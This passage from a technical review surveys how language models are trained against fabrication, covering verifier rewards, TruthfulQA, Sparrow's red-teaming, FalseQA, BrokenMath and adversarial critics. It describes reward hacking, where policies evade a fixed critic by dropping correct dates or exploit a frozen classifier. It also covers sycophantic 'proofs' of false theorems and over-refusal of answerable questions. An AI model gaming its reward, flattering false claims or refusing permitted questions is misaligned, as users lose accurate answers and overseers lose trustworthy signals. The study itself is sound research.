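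The ablations suggest that the details of the binary reward matter. Converting VeriScore to 0 or 1 at a cut-off of 0.5 still lowered quality, so a binary scale alone isn't enough to preserve it. When the same verifier rated each whole response from 0 to 10, the policy learned to write in styles that the verifier rated highly.

Binary RAR does not reward detail, so only the penalty for drifting from the starting model helps preserve it. With β = 0.001, the factor e^(r/β) in the formula for the best policy is e^1000 for a response that passes and 1 for one that fails, so in theory the best policy is effectively the starting model with its failing responses removed. The passing responses keep their original proportions, so a detailed answer without errors does not become less likely relative to a brief one that passes. Brief answers still become more common overall, because a larger share of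 them pass.

In practice, training can do worse than this. In one ablation, β = 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The main runs used 0.001 for Qwen3-8B and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B, and stopped if the score on any general-ability benchmark fell by more than 10%.

### Claims on which the sources are silent

The support test and the contradiction test give the same result when the evidence either supports or contradicts a claim. When the evidence does neither, the claim fails the support test but passes the contradiction test. The table shows which test each method uses during training.

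| Method | Test in training | Basis for the classification |
|---|---|---|
| FactTune, with Wikipedia | Support | Counts claims that the article supports |
| FactTune, without sources | Neither | Measures agreement among the model's own answers |
| RLFH | Support | Unverifiable statements lose reward |
| KnowRL | Support | Counts supported facts in the reasoning |
| Meta's combined reward | Support | Uses VeriScore's count of supported claims |
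| Binary RAR | Contradiction | Gives 0 only if the verifier finds a conflict |

According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), VeriScore labels each extracted claim either supported or unsupported, so a claim that the search results don't mention counts as unsupported. Chen, Asai and colleagues at one point define a correct response as one whose every statement has support, but their reward formula tests only for contradictions. Their evaluation of long answers tests for support, so a true claim that no document mentions is not penalised in training but counts as a hallucination in their results.

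Min and colleagues' annotators wrongly marked one such claim as unsupported. PerplexityAI wrote that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul*, a Romanian newspaper. Wikipedia's page on the newspaper confirms this, but its page on Arbore doesn't mention it.

Suppose a checker retrieves only Arbore's page, and an answer makes ten claims, all of which are on that page except the claim in question. A support test rejects that claim, so the share of accepted claims falls to 0.9. RLFH would put a negative reward on the statement, and an all-or-nothing reward based on support would give the whole answer 0. Binary RAR tests for contradictions, and it gives the answer 1 because nothing on the page conflicts with the claim.

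Inventions can pass the contradiction test just as easily. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. Only 13 conflicted with a specific sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were marked unsupported mostly because the page omitted something it should have included if it were true, such as Julia Faye's appearance in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. A verifier that looks for a conflicting passage would accept such claims whether or not they are true.

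This leniency matters most for obscure subjects, where models fabricate most and there is the least information in the documents to check them against. Chen, Asai and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than three retrieved documents, because sparse evidence is often not enough to detect an error.

A claim can pass some support tests even if no source states it outright. FactTune's checker uses natural language inference to judge whether a claim follows from a text, so it can accept a simple consequence of the article. A conclusion that combines two documents is harder to check, because the search may return only one of them. With VeriScore, a conjecture may go unchecked if the extractor doesn't classify it as verifiable, and it would then receive neither reward nor penalty for precision.

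### Citations that exist

The narrowest claim a checker can test is that a cited work exists. A program can extract the title, authors and year from a citation, search a bibliographic index such as Crossref, and give a reward only if a record matches. If the index covered dissertations, the program would reject all three titles that language models invented for Adam Kalai's thesis.

Looking up citations in a bibliographic index is a support test, but the index is unusually complete. Most recent journal articles have a record, so a missing record is strong evidence that the model fabricated the citation. The evidence is weaker for old books and unpublished reports. The check applies only to citations, so it doesn't penalise a new conclusion unless the developer also requires a citation for every claim.

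A real source may not support the claim it is cited for. In an example from Min and colleagues, Wikipedia stated that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for a first-time director. The news article it cited did not support this, and a table in Wikipedia listed only one such award. PerplexityAI repeated the error. A reward based only on whether cited sources exist would have counted the article as a valid citation. Min and colleagues also found little correlation between PerplexityAI's citations and its factual precision.

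A policy can exploit this reward by citing the same well-known paper for every claim. To prevent that, the checker has to read the cited paper and judge whether it supports the claim. This takes as much work as any other support test, and it can reject a correct conclusion that goes beyond what the paper states.

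## Adversarial prompts, false examples and trained critics

A claim checker grades only what a model writes, and ordinary questions may rarely bring out the model's worst errors. Developers therefore also search for errors, using several methods called "adversarial training". The term comes from research on image classifiers, which can mislabel a photograph when noise too faint for people to notice is added. Researchers train the classifier on such photographs, with the correct labels, to make it less sensitive to the noise.

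Researchers who study fabrication seldom use such tiny changes. Some write questions designed to draw false answers from a model. Others falsify a good answer and train the model to prefer the original. Still others train a second model, a critic, to find errors in the first model's answers.

### TruthfulQA and Sparrow

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. They tried an initial batch on GPT-3 and discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. The questions were meant to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that a model learns because its training text makes them probable. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model replied that you will have seven years of bad luck, while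 the smallest explained what a mirror is.

The most truthful model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. The largest models in a family were generally the least truthful. On questions with the same syntax but no misconception, larger models did better than smaller ones, which suggests that the misconceptions, rather than the wording, caused the errors.

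"No comment" counts as truthful on this benchmark, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by never answering. Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether answers were informative. The person gave answers that were both truthful and informative 87% of the time, compared with 21% for GPT-3.

TruthfulQA is meant only for testing models. Its rules exclude training on the questions or showing some of them in the prompt, and Lin and colleagues suspect that doing either would overstate a model's truthfulness on real tasks. A model trained on the questions could memorise 817 answers and still repeat other misconceptions. OpenAI likewise used its adversarial factuality questions to evaluate GPT-4.

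DeepMind used adversarial prompts to both test and train its dialogue model, Sparrow. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues showed participants one rule at a time, such as a ban on financial advice, and asked them to get the model to break it. The participants then marked whether the model had broken the rule. A reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that a conversation breaks a given rule. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward combined this estimate with a score for how much people would like the response. Some training conversations began with the participants' adversarial dialogues or with hostile questions from another language model.

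When participants probed the trained model, it broke the target rule in 8% of conversations. Training on people's preferences alone had increased violations. The rule score and the adversarial dialogues each reduced them, and using both reduced them most.

This tells us little about fabrication, because most of the rules concern harm. The rules on correctness cover errors that raters might otherwise overlook, such as a claim to have a physical body. In a separate check of conversations with ordinary factual questions, Glaese and colleagues judged around 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. Although Sparrow had become harder to talk into breaking its rules, they add that anyone looking for false answers would easily find them.

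### False premises and missing information

The question "Are tigers' eggs bigger than chicken's eggs?" has a false premise. GPT-3 answered yes, but it answered no when asked directly whether tigers lay eggs. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) concludes from such cases that models often have the knowledge to reject the premise but need training to use it.

For the FalseQA dataset, 20 annotators wrote 2,365 questions with false premises and edited each one, as lightly as possible, into a question with a true premise. For example, "List a software that is developed by Edison" became a question about Bill Gates. Without such pairs, a model might learn to reject any question written in the style of the annotators' trick questions. FalseQA has separate training and test questions.

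The table shows how training affected MACAW-11B, a question-answering model. The ordinary questions come from another benchmark, ARC-DA. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference answer.

| Training | False premises detected | Ordinary questions wrongly rejected | F1 on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 0% | 55.0 |
| 256 pairs | 81.3% | 23.9% | 23.9 |
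| 256 pairs, plus ordinary questions | 72.1% | 1.8% | 30.4 |
| All 1,187 pairs | 88.8% | 12.6% | 32.3 |
| All 1,187 pairs, plus ordinary questions | 85.6% | 1.4% | 49.1 |

After training on 256 pairs alone, the model rejected almost a quarter of ordinary questions, although half of its training questions had true premises. The rejection rate varied widely between runs. Training on true-premise questions evidently did not stop the model from rejecting questions of a different kind, so Hu and colleagues had to mix some of those into the training. They report that the final model does well on both kinds, but its F1 on ordinary questions was still about 6 points below the original model's. Some of that loss may reflect different wording rather than worse answers.

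The false premises in FalseQA contradict common knowledge, and the true ones are mostly familiar, so neither group tests whether the trained model would reject a true premise that almost nobody has heard of.

Later researchers have used FalseQA only as a test, as in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023). *Stick to What You Know* (2026) combines it with questions in which a nonexistent concept replaces a random noun. One of the paper's fine-tuning methods, Recall Rewrite, made the model refuse many more of the unanswerable questions. But the same model also refused most often in a separate test of factual accuracy, so part of the improvement may come from refusing more in general.

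Questions with missing information require a different skill, because the model has to notice that a quantity it needs is absent. Song and colleagues mixed unanswerable problems into their maths training. These problems lacked a key quantity or the question itself, or contained a vague or impossible condition. When they made up 10% of the mix, three of the four models learned to refuse between 79% and 85% of unanswerable word problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, refused only 4%. It began to refuse reliably when the share was 30%, so the share needed may vary between models.

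*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training a model to refuse unanswerable questions was straightforward and did not reduce its performance on other tasks. Song and colleagues found small losses on most solvable problems, so the effect on performance seems to depend on the data and the model.

### Invitations to prove false theorems

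For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had GPT-5-mini use the solutions to turn them into plausible but false statements. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then refined or discarded the results, leaving 504. For example, a problem to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root became one to prove that it has none.

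They gave the altered problems to ten models available in 2025 and called a response sycophantic if it failed to notice the flaw and "proved" the false statement. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, at 29.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 the highest, at 70.2%. On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 47.7% of the false statements when it couldn't solve the original problem, and still accepted 21.5% when it could. Models that solved more of the original problems were generally less sycophantic, so newer models may do considerably better.

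The true and altered theorems look alike, and the competitions took place after most of the models' training data ended. A model is therefore unlikely to have a source to recall and has to find a flaw or a counterexample. Such data is well suited to training against fabrication without penalising novelty, because the reward for rejecting the false theorem and proving the true one depends on the mathematics, regardless of whether the theorem is new.

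Petrov and colleagues tried training on data of this kind, keeping the 504 problems for testing. They collected about 15,000 other problems and altered half of them, this time without a human check. Qwen3-4B then wrote responses. The researchers kept responses to altered problems only if they disproved the false statement and recovered the original theorem, and kept responses to unaltered problems if they attempted a solution. From the remaining 13,000 responses, they drew a smaller training set, 90% of which concerned altered problems.

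Supervised fine-tuning on this set lowered Qwen3-4B's sycophancy rate only from 55.6% to 51.0%. The share of original problems it solved rose from 33.4% to 37.9%, so a training set dominated by false theorems did not make it worse at proving true ones. The small effect may be due to the filter. Qwen3-4B wrote all the examples itself, so they covered only flaws that it could already find. Having the same model repeatedly check and revise its solutions, without any training, lowered the sycophancy rate to 43.1%.

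### Deliberately false answers

A developer can also put the falsehood in the answer. For example, a program changes the year in "Marie Curie was born in 1867 in Warsaw" to 1876, and the developer adds both sentences to the training data as a preference pair, with the false one as the rejected response.

The DPO loss depends on how far training has changed the log-probability of each sentence. The words before the year have the same context in both sentences, so their contributions cancel, and the update comes from the year and the words after it. Two answers written independently would also differ in length, tone and order, and the model could learn from those differences too.

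Even when the two answers in each pair are closely matched, a model trained on thousands of pairs can lower the loss by learning to recognise which answers someone has altered, rather than which are true. Suppose 90% of the altered answers and 10% of the originals contain some mark, such as an oddly round number. A rule that favours the unmarked answer, and guesses when both or neither have the mark, picks the right answer in 90% of pairs without using any knowledge of the subject.

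Random substitutions give the model an especially harmful cue for spotting false examples, because they usually make a sentence less probable. The model can then learn to favour whatever is more familiar, a rule that fails whenever the truth is surprising and would count against a new correct inference. If the program instead creates falsehoods by adding claims that no reference contains, the model can learn to treat absence from the reference as a sign of falsehood, which would count against a true conclusion that nobody has written down.

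*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) shows that an irrelevant phrase in training data can affect what a model learns. The models were trained on safety responses that explained a concern without openly refusing. When every response began with "Thank you for asking!", the models refused more harmless requests than models trained on the same responses without the phrase. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it is only indirect evidence about preference pairs.

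To train Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues added a randomly chosen response from elsewhere in their data to each comparison as a bad answer. These responses came from the same collection as the others, so their style did not give them away. But they were bad answers only because they were off topic, and they might have been true. The reward model could learn to reject them by checking relevance, so they did not train it to detect fabrication.

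When GPT-4 corrected its own answers to make preference pairs, the altered answer was the preferred one rather than the rejected one. If removing hallucinations made an answer shorter, the reward model could learn to favour shorter answers.

Another weakness of invented errors is that the model may never make them. DPO's loss depends on the factor by which a probability changes, so reducing the probability of a false answer from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the loss as much as reducing it from 10% to 0.01%, but only the second change makes a difference to users. Falsehoods taken from the model's own responses are more useful, if someone can find them.

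### A critic trained against the model

*RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic, describes a way to find such errors without checking every claim. The policy writes an answer, a critic points to a likely error, and an outside validator decides whether it really is an error.

Let s be the prompt, a the answer and c a requirement, such as that the birth year is correct. R(s, a, c) is 1 if the answer meets the requirement and 0 if it does not. An answer is fully correct only if its lowest R is 1, so the aim is a policy that maximises the average of

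min over c of R(s, a, c)

This is the worst-case objective, and it amounts to an all-or-nothing reward. Computing it directly would require a check of every claim. *RLAC* therefore lets the critic choose one requirement, and trains the policy to raise the average R while training the critic to lower it:

max over policies, min over critics, of the average of R(s, a, c)

The two objectives agree if the critic finds an error whenever there is one, but real critics sometimes miss errors. In the earlier example, two of the answer's ten claims are wrong. A critic that picks one claim at random finds an error 20% of the time, so the answer's average reward is 0.8, the same as its share of accepted claims. A perfect critic always finds an error, so the reward is 0. As the critic improves, the reward therefore moves from the share of accepted claims towards 1 for an answer with no errors and 0 for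 any other.

This training resembles adversarial training for image classifiers in form, but its inner step searches for the most damaging criticism of the output instead of the most damaging change to the input.

#### One round of training

In the experiments on biographies, the policy and the critic both start as copies of the same model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B. A round has four steps:

1. The policy writes ten biographies of each person.
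2. The critic reads each biography and names a claim that is probably false. It makes four such proposals per biography, which also provide material for its own training.
3. The validator, which is FActScore's automated check, determines whether the claim appears in the biography and whether it is correct according to Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. If it is correct, the policy earns 1 and the critic 0.
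4. DPO updates both models.

To update the policy, the researchers pair a biography that passed with one of the same person that failed, and DPO makes the first more probable relative to the second. They update the critic the same way, but with two proposals about one biography. DPO favours a proposal that exposed an error over one that named a correct claim or a claim the biography doesn't make, so the critic learns to find errors that the validator will confirm.

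Checking only one claim per response makes the comparisons noisier. Suppose two biographies make 20 claims each, one with a single error and the other with three. If the critic picked claims at random, they would fail 5% and 15% of the time. When one passed and the other failed, the more accurate biography would be preferred about 77% of the time. FactTune, which ranks responses by their share of supported claims, would rank these two correctly every time if the verdicts were reliable, but it would need 40 checks.

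#### Results on biographies

The researchers trained on 120 people and tested on 50 others. These are the results for Qwen3-8B when it was prompted to write eight sentences. ArmoRM is a reward model that scores the whole response without looking anything up.

| Training | Factual precision | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | 22.51 | 11.97 | – |
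| ArmoRM | 0.723 | 23.31 | 8.92 | – |
| FactTune | 0.867 | 25.10 | 3.84 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 0.889 | 24.33 | 3.03 | 76,800 |

RLAC removed about three quarters of the wrong facts, and the number of correct ones rose slightly. Its main advantage over FactTune is that it used less than a fifth as many checks. Its biographies had on average 0.81 fewer wrong facts than FactTune's, but also 0.77 fewer correct ones. For four-sentence biographies, the difference in precision was even smaller (0.796 against 0.786). On the smaller Qwen3-4B, RLAC's eight-sentence biographies had more correct facts and fewer wrong ones than FactTune's.

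The prompts fixed the number of sentences, so the policy could do little to avoid errors by writing less. An all-or-nothing reward encourages short answers, so RLAC might shorten them more if the prompts didn't set a length.

#### Early mistakes and fixed critics

At the start of training, Qwen3-8B's precision fell from 0.653 to 0.641. *RLAC* attributes this to the critic, which had not yet learned to identify the most obvious errors and often made trivial or mistaken criticisms. The validator should prevent a mistaken criticism from penalising a true claim. But when it rejects the criticism, the biography passes even if it contains other errors, and the update can make those errors more likely. The drop is small for a test on 50 people, and precision later rose well above its starting point.

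The researchers also trained a policy against a critic that they did not update. The figures for this comparison match those for Qwen3-4B with eight sentences:

| Training | Factual precision | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.619 | 19.62 | 12.08 |
| Fixed critic | 0.825 | 17.77 | 3.77 |
| Trained critic | 0.817 | 21.58 | 4.84 |
| Random verdicts from the validator | 0.607 | 19.84 | 12.83 |

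Training against the fixed critic gave slightly higher precision, but the policy stated 3.81 fewer correct facts per biography than with the trained critic, and fewer than before training. *RLAC* explains that the policy learned to evade the critic's fixed habits. For example, if a critic nearly always flags dates, a policy can avoid being flagged by leaving out dates, including ones it would have stated correctly.

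The validator's verdicts support this explanation. The share of the fixed critic's proposals that were correct facts quickly rose to about 81%. That is close to the precision of the trained policy's biographies, so by then the critic was finding errors hardly more often than random picks would have. The trained critic's share was only about 60% by the sixteenth round, so around 40% of its proposals still exposed an error.

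A fixed critic can still have practical advantages. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses a small classifier that estimates the risk of hallucination from the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. The classifier learns from a separate set of examples and is then frozen, so it gives the policy a stable reward and needs no outside check during reinforcement learning. But because no validator corrects the classifier, the policy can keep exploiting any flaw it finds.

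#### The validator sets the limit

Training with random verdicts slightly lowered precision. A critic can only draw attention to a claim, and what the policy learns depends on the verdict.

FActScore tests whether Wikipedia supports a claim, so a true claim that Wikipedia doesn't contain can fail, and the critic is then rewarded for choosing it. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, of which one is false and one is true but missing from Wikipedia. A critic that picked one claim at random would choose the missing one 5% of the time. A critic that has learned to predict the validator's rejections, but can't tell these two claims apart, would choose it half the time. Training the critic can therefore concentrate the penalty on correct claims that the source lacks. *RLAC* does not measure how often this happened.

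RLAC can also use a validator that needs no source. In a second experiment, the policy wrote programs, the critic proposed test cases, and the validator compared each program's behaviour with a simulated solution's. A program that nobody has written before can pass this check, provided the simulated solution is right. The average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on several coding benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for a method that ran all the available tests. RLAC ran about 192,000 test cases during training, and the other method ran about 7.86 million.

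A fixed critic became less effective here too. The share of its test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the adapting critic's share stayed above 39%. On HumanEval, a standard coding test with 164 problems, the policy trained against the fixed critic solved 92.1% and the one trained against the adapting critic solved 93.3%, a difference of only two problems.

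### Resistance to other attacks

Training made it harder to get Sparrow to break most of its rules, but gave no clear protection against probing for stereotypes, insults, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest this is partly because they collected less data for these rules, to protect participants' well-being. Sparrow also often found convincing search results to support medical claims. If the missing data was part of the reason, practice against one rule probably did not protect the others well.

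Song and colleagues' models seem to be a counterexample, because training on unanswerable maths problems also made them refuse unanswerable factual questions. But all the answerable questions in the evaluation were about mathematics or physics. A model that had learned to refuse every question outside those subjects would have got the same results. Ruling this out would have required factual questions that the models could answer.

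Checking how often a model refuses answerable questions can considerably change how its hallucination rate is interpreted. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) describes results from the HalluLens benchmark in which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate on one factual task, counting only the questions it attempted. It also refused 56.77% of the questions that had an answer.

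A model produces different false answers in different ways, which is one obstacle to carry-over. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates false answers that rely on a strong association with the subject from those that don't. A model may state that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because his name often occurs near "Chicago". If it has no information about Brenda Johnston, it may guess that she was born in Portland without any such association.

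The researchers sorted the errors by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. In Llama-3-8B, answers based on false associations had internal states much like those of correct answers, while unassociated guesses had different internal states. Detectors based on these states or on the model's confidence did well on unassociated guesses but poorly on false associations.

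Cheang and colleagues then trained the model to refuse one type of error while keeping its correct answers. It learned to refuse 82% of questions that led to unassociated guesses, but only 33% of those that led to false associations, even when it was trained on that type. Training on invented names and nonexistent concepts is therefore unlikely to do much to reduce the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, which also rest on learned associations. The frozen attention-based critic may miss false associations too, since it also depends on internal signals.

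How often a model accepts a false theorem depends on the type of problem and on who appears to have proposed the theorem. Qwen3-235B accepted false statements 22.5 percentage points more often in proof problems than in final-answer problems of similar difficulty, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 18.3 points less often. When Petrov and colleagues arranged conversations so that a false theorem appeared to be the model's own suggestion, models "proved" it up to 15.6 points more often than in the standard test. A model that has learned to question a user's theorem may still accept one that appears to be its own, which is a particular risk when researchers use models to generate new conjectures.

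Penalising errors in reasoning may generalise better than training on particular prompts. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) compares ordinary GRPO, which rewards only the final answer, with a method that also penalises reasoning steps the source text doesn't support. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the second method's relative advantage grew to 23.80% under adversarial attack. Ordinary GRPO had reinforced unfaithful reasoning whenever it led to a correct answer, and this became apparent under attack.

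## Whether the model learns facts or learns when to hold back

A model that fabricates less after training may have learned more facts, become better at estimating which of its answers are right, or become less willing to give answers it is unsure of. Any of these changes could lower the error rate on the training questions, but their effects on other questions would differ.

New facts help only with questions about those facts, so on unrelated questions the model should give about as many right and wrong answers as before. If training has only made the model abstain more often, it should do so on any subject and give fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. The answers it withholds should be mostly wrong if it has become better at predicting which of its answers are right.

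A model that has only become more reluctant to answer can seem better at judging what it knows, because it drops its least confident answers first. Suppose a model answers 100 questions on a new subject and gets 40 right, and after training it answers 50 and gets 35 right. Its accuracy on the questions it attempts has risen from 40% to 70%. If 35 of the original model's 50 most confident answers were also right, training changed only the confidence at which the model abstains. If only 25 were right, training improved the model's estimate of which answers are right.

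Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI reasoning models from 2025 on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The newer model therefore showed no gain in factual knowledge. Its abstentions weren't random either, because attempting 48% of the questions at o4-mini's accuracy would have given only about 12% correct answers. But the two models may differ in much more than the penalty for errors, so controlled experiments are needed to establish what caused the abstentions.

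### How models answer unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a fine-tuned model does when a question requires information that pretraining didn't give it. When a fine-tuning example concerns something familiar, the pretrained model already has associations between the question and the answer, and training can build on them. When the example is unfamiliar, the model has no such associations. It can still lower the loss by learning a single set of response probabilities that does best on average over all the unfamiliar examples:

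P_unf = the distribution P that minimises the sum of L(P, s_i) over the unfamiliar examples i

Here L is the loss and s_i is the target answer or reward rule for example i. The formula doesn't include the question, so P_unf is a guess made without using it. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on this guess whenever a test question was unfamiliar.

They tested the prediction on Llama 2 7B. To measure how unfamiliar a trivia question was, they sampled 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counted the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned three copies on questions from TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, with different target answers:

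| Target answers in training | Behaviour on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | Mostly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | Mostly "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" targets, placed at random | A mix that doesn't depend on familiarity |

Both abstaining models were trained on equally many "I don't know" targets, but the control, whose targets were placed at random, did not learn to abstain where it lacked the facts. The other model did, so it must have used some internal signal of familiarity. The training contained no new facts about the unfamiliar questions, so it probably taught the model to abstain in response to a signal that pretraining had already produced.

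A multiple-choice experiment makes the fallback easier to see. In one training set, the target answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over options A to D, and in another they were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached the distribution of those answers in its own training set.

The same thing happened under reinforcement learning. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. Abstaining scored −3 in the first run and 0 in the second, so in the second run answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 60%. On unfamiliar questions, the model came to guess more often in the first run and abstain more often in the second.

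Kang and colleagues drew their test questions from the same datasets as their training questions, so they didn't test whether a model that learns when to abstain on one kind of question also abstains correctly on another. The R-Tuning results suggest it may not, since a model that had learned to refuse some factual questions also refused maths problems it could solve.

### Reward models that underrate the unfamiliar

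A reward model is itself a fine-tuned language model, so it also needs a default score for claims it has no information about. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to score an answer 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't. When all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were correct, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers at test time, including false ones. When they were all false, it gave unfamiliar answers low scores.

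Kang and colleagues argue that a reward model does more damage when its scores are too high than when they are too low. Suppose it should give 2 points for each true claim and −3 for each false one. If it scores a false claim as true, training rewards the policy for inventing more. Scoring a true claim as false teaches the policy to leave that claim out, which makes the text less informative but not less accurate.

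They therefore designed what they call a conservative reward model, for biographies and for plot summaries of books and films. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model, Llama 2 7B, to write the texts.
2. Sample texts from it.
3. Score each text with FActScore, at 2 points per supported fact and −3 per unsupported one.
4. Train a reward model, also starting from Llama 2 7B, to predict these scores.

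The writing model and the reward model share pretrained knowledge, so a person unfamiliar to one is unfamiliar to the other. When the writing model describes such a person, it mostly invents facts, and the text gets a low score. The reward model learns from these examples to give low scores whenever the subject is unfamiliar.

For comparison, Kang and colleagues trained a standard reward model on texts by GPT-3.5, which could write true claims about subjects that Llama 2 7B had no information on. The training data therefore gave high scores to claims the reward model couldn't assess. The reward model vastly overestimated the scores of texts on unfamiliar subjects. The table gives the average share of true facts in the final models' texts.

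| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two policies trained by reinforcement learning stated about the same number of true facts, so the gain came from stating fewer false ones. For the film *The Whales of August*, the supervised model named a town, two characters and the actresses who played them, and got some of these details wrong. The policy trained with the conservative reward model wrote only that the film is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine.

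The method worked without giving the policy any reference texts, and it needs far fewer FActScore checks than scoring every response during reinforcement learning. But it gives a correct claim about an obscure subject the same low score as a fabricated one. The experiment counted only facts that Wikipedia supports, so it didn't measure how many true claims missing from Wikipedia the policy stopped making.

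### What happens when fine-tuning adds facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that teaching a model new facts by supervised fine-tuning can make it worse at stating facts it already had. Supplying missing facts this way may therefore not reduce fabrication overall.

The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions made from a database of facts, such as where a place is or who founded a company. They asked the base model each question ten times, with a different set of example questions each time. Each time, they collected the answer the model produced by always choosing the most probable next token, plus 16 randomly sampled answers. They used these answers to sort the facts into four categories. They then fine-tuned the model on each category separately, with training sets of equal size,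 and tested it on other questions from all four.

| Category | Base model's answers before fine-tuning | Test accuracy, stopped early | Test accuracy, trained to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always correct | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes correct | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | Only some random samples correct | 39.2% | 35.4% |
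| Unknown | Never correct | 37.5% | 25.8% |

"Stopped early" means after five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked. "Trained to the end" means 50 passes, by which time the model had memorised every training answer. The test questions were not in the training data and the model had no option to abstain, so Gekhman and colleagues count wrong answers as hallucinations.

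Full training on unknown facts made the model worse even at questions the base model had always answered correctly. Accuracy on these "highly known" test questions was 95.6% at the early stop and 55.8% after full training, so the loss happened during the later passes, when the model was memorising new answers. Stopping early prevented most of the harm because the model took much longer to learn unknown facts than known ones.

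Gekhman and colleagues also mixed known and unknown facts in different proportions and fitted a line to the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% at the end of training.

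The line was similar for seven types of question that never appeared in training, with coefficients of 3.2 and −3.0. Training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places could therefore make it worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues infer that the model had learned to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. On this reading, a change in its willingness to answer had spread to questions unlike those in training.

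Another possible explanation is that answers learned during fine-tuning become more probable even in unrelated contexts, as happened in research described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). If so, the new errors should often be names from the training data, whereas a general habit of guessing could produce any plausible name. Accuracy scores don't distinguish between these explanations. The paper also criticises earlier studies for mixing several types of knowledge in training, and separates them to see which types cause hallucinations and on which tasks.

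The table also contains evidence that training can help a model retrieve answers it already partly knows, which is different from learning new facts or learning to hold back. With early stopping, training on maybe-known facts gave 69.9% accuracy on other maybe-known facts, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known ones. Better retrieval may also explain some of the gain in correct answers after training against fabrication.

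Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", in a set that was half known and half unknown. With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of test questions, and 61.8% of those answers were correct. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3% and wrong ones from 57.0% to 22.4%. Abstaining at random on the same number of questions would have left only 25.2% correct, so the model abstained more often on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Training past the early stop no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

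These results come from one model and short answers. Gekhman and colleagues cite another 2024 study, which used multiple-choice questions and shorter training runs, and its results agree with theirs. They did not test whether reinforcement learning on new facts does the same harm.

### Features for known and unknown names

The behavioural results imply that a model carries some signal of what it can recall. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for that signal inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large set. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and many respond to something a person can recognise.

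Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if a model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. For each feature, they computed how often it was active on known names minus how often it was active on unknown ones, then looked for features that scored well on all four subjects. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "The Beatles song 'Yellow Submarine'", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "The Beatles song 'Turquoise Submarine'".

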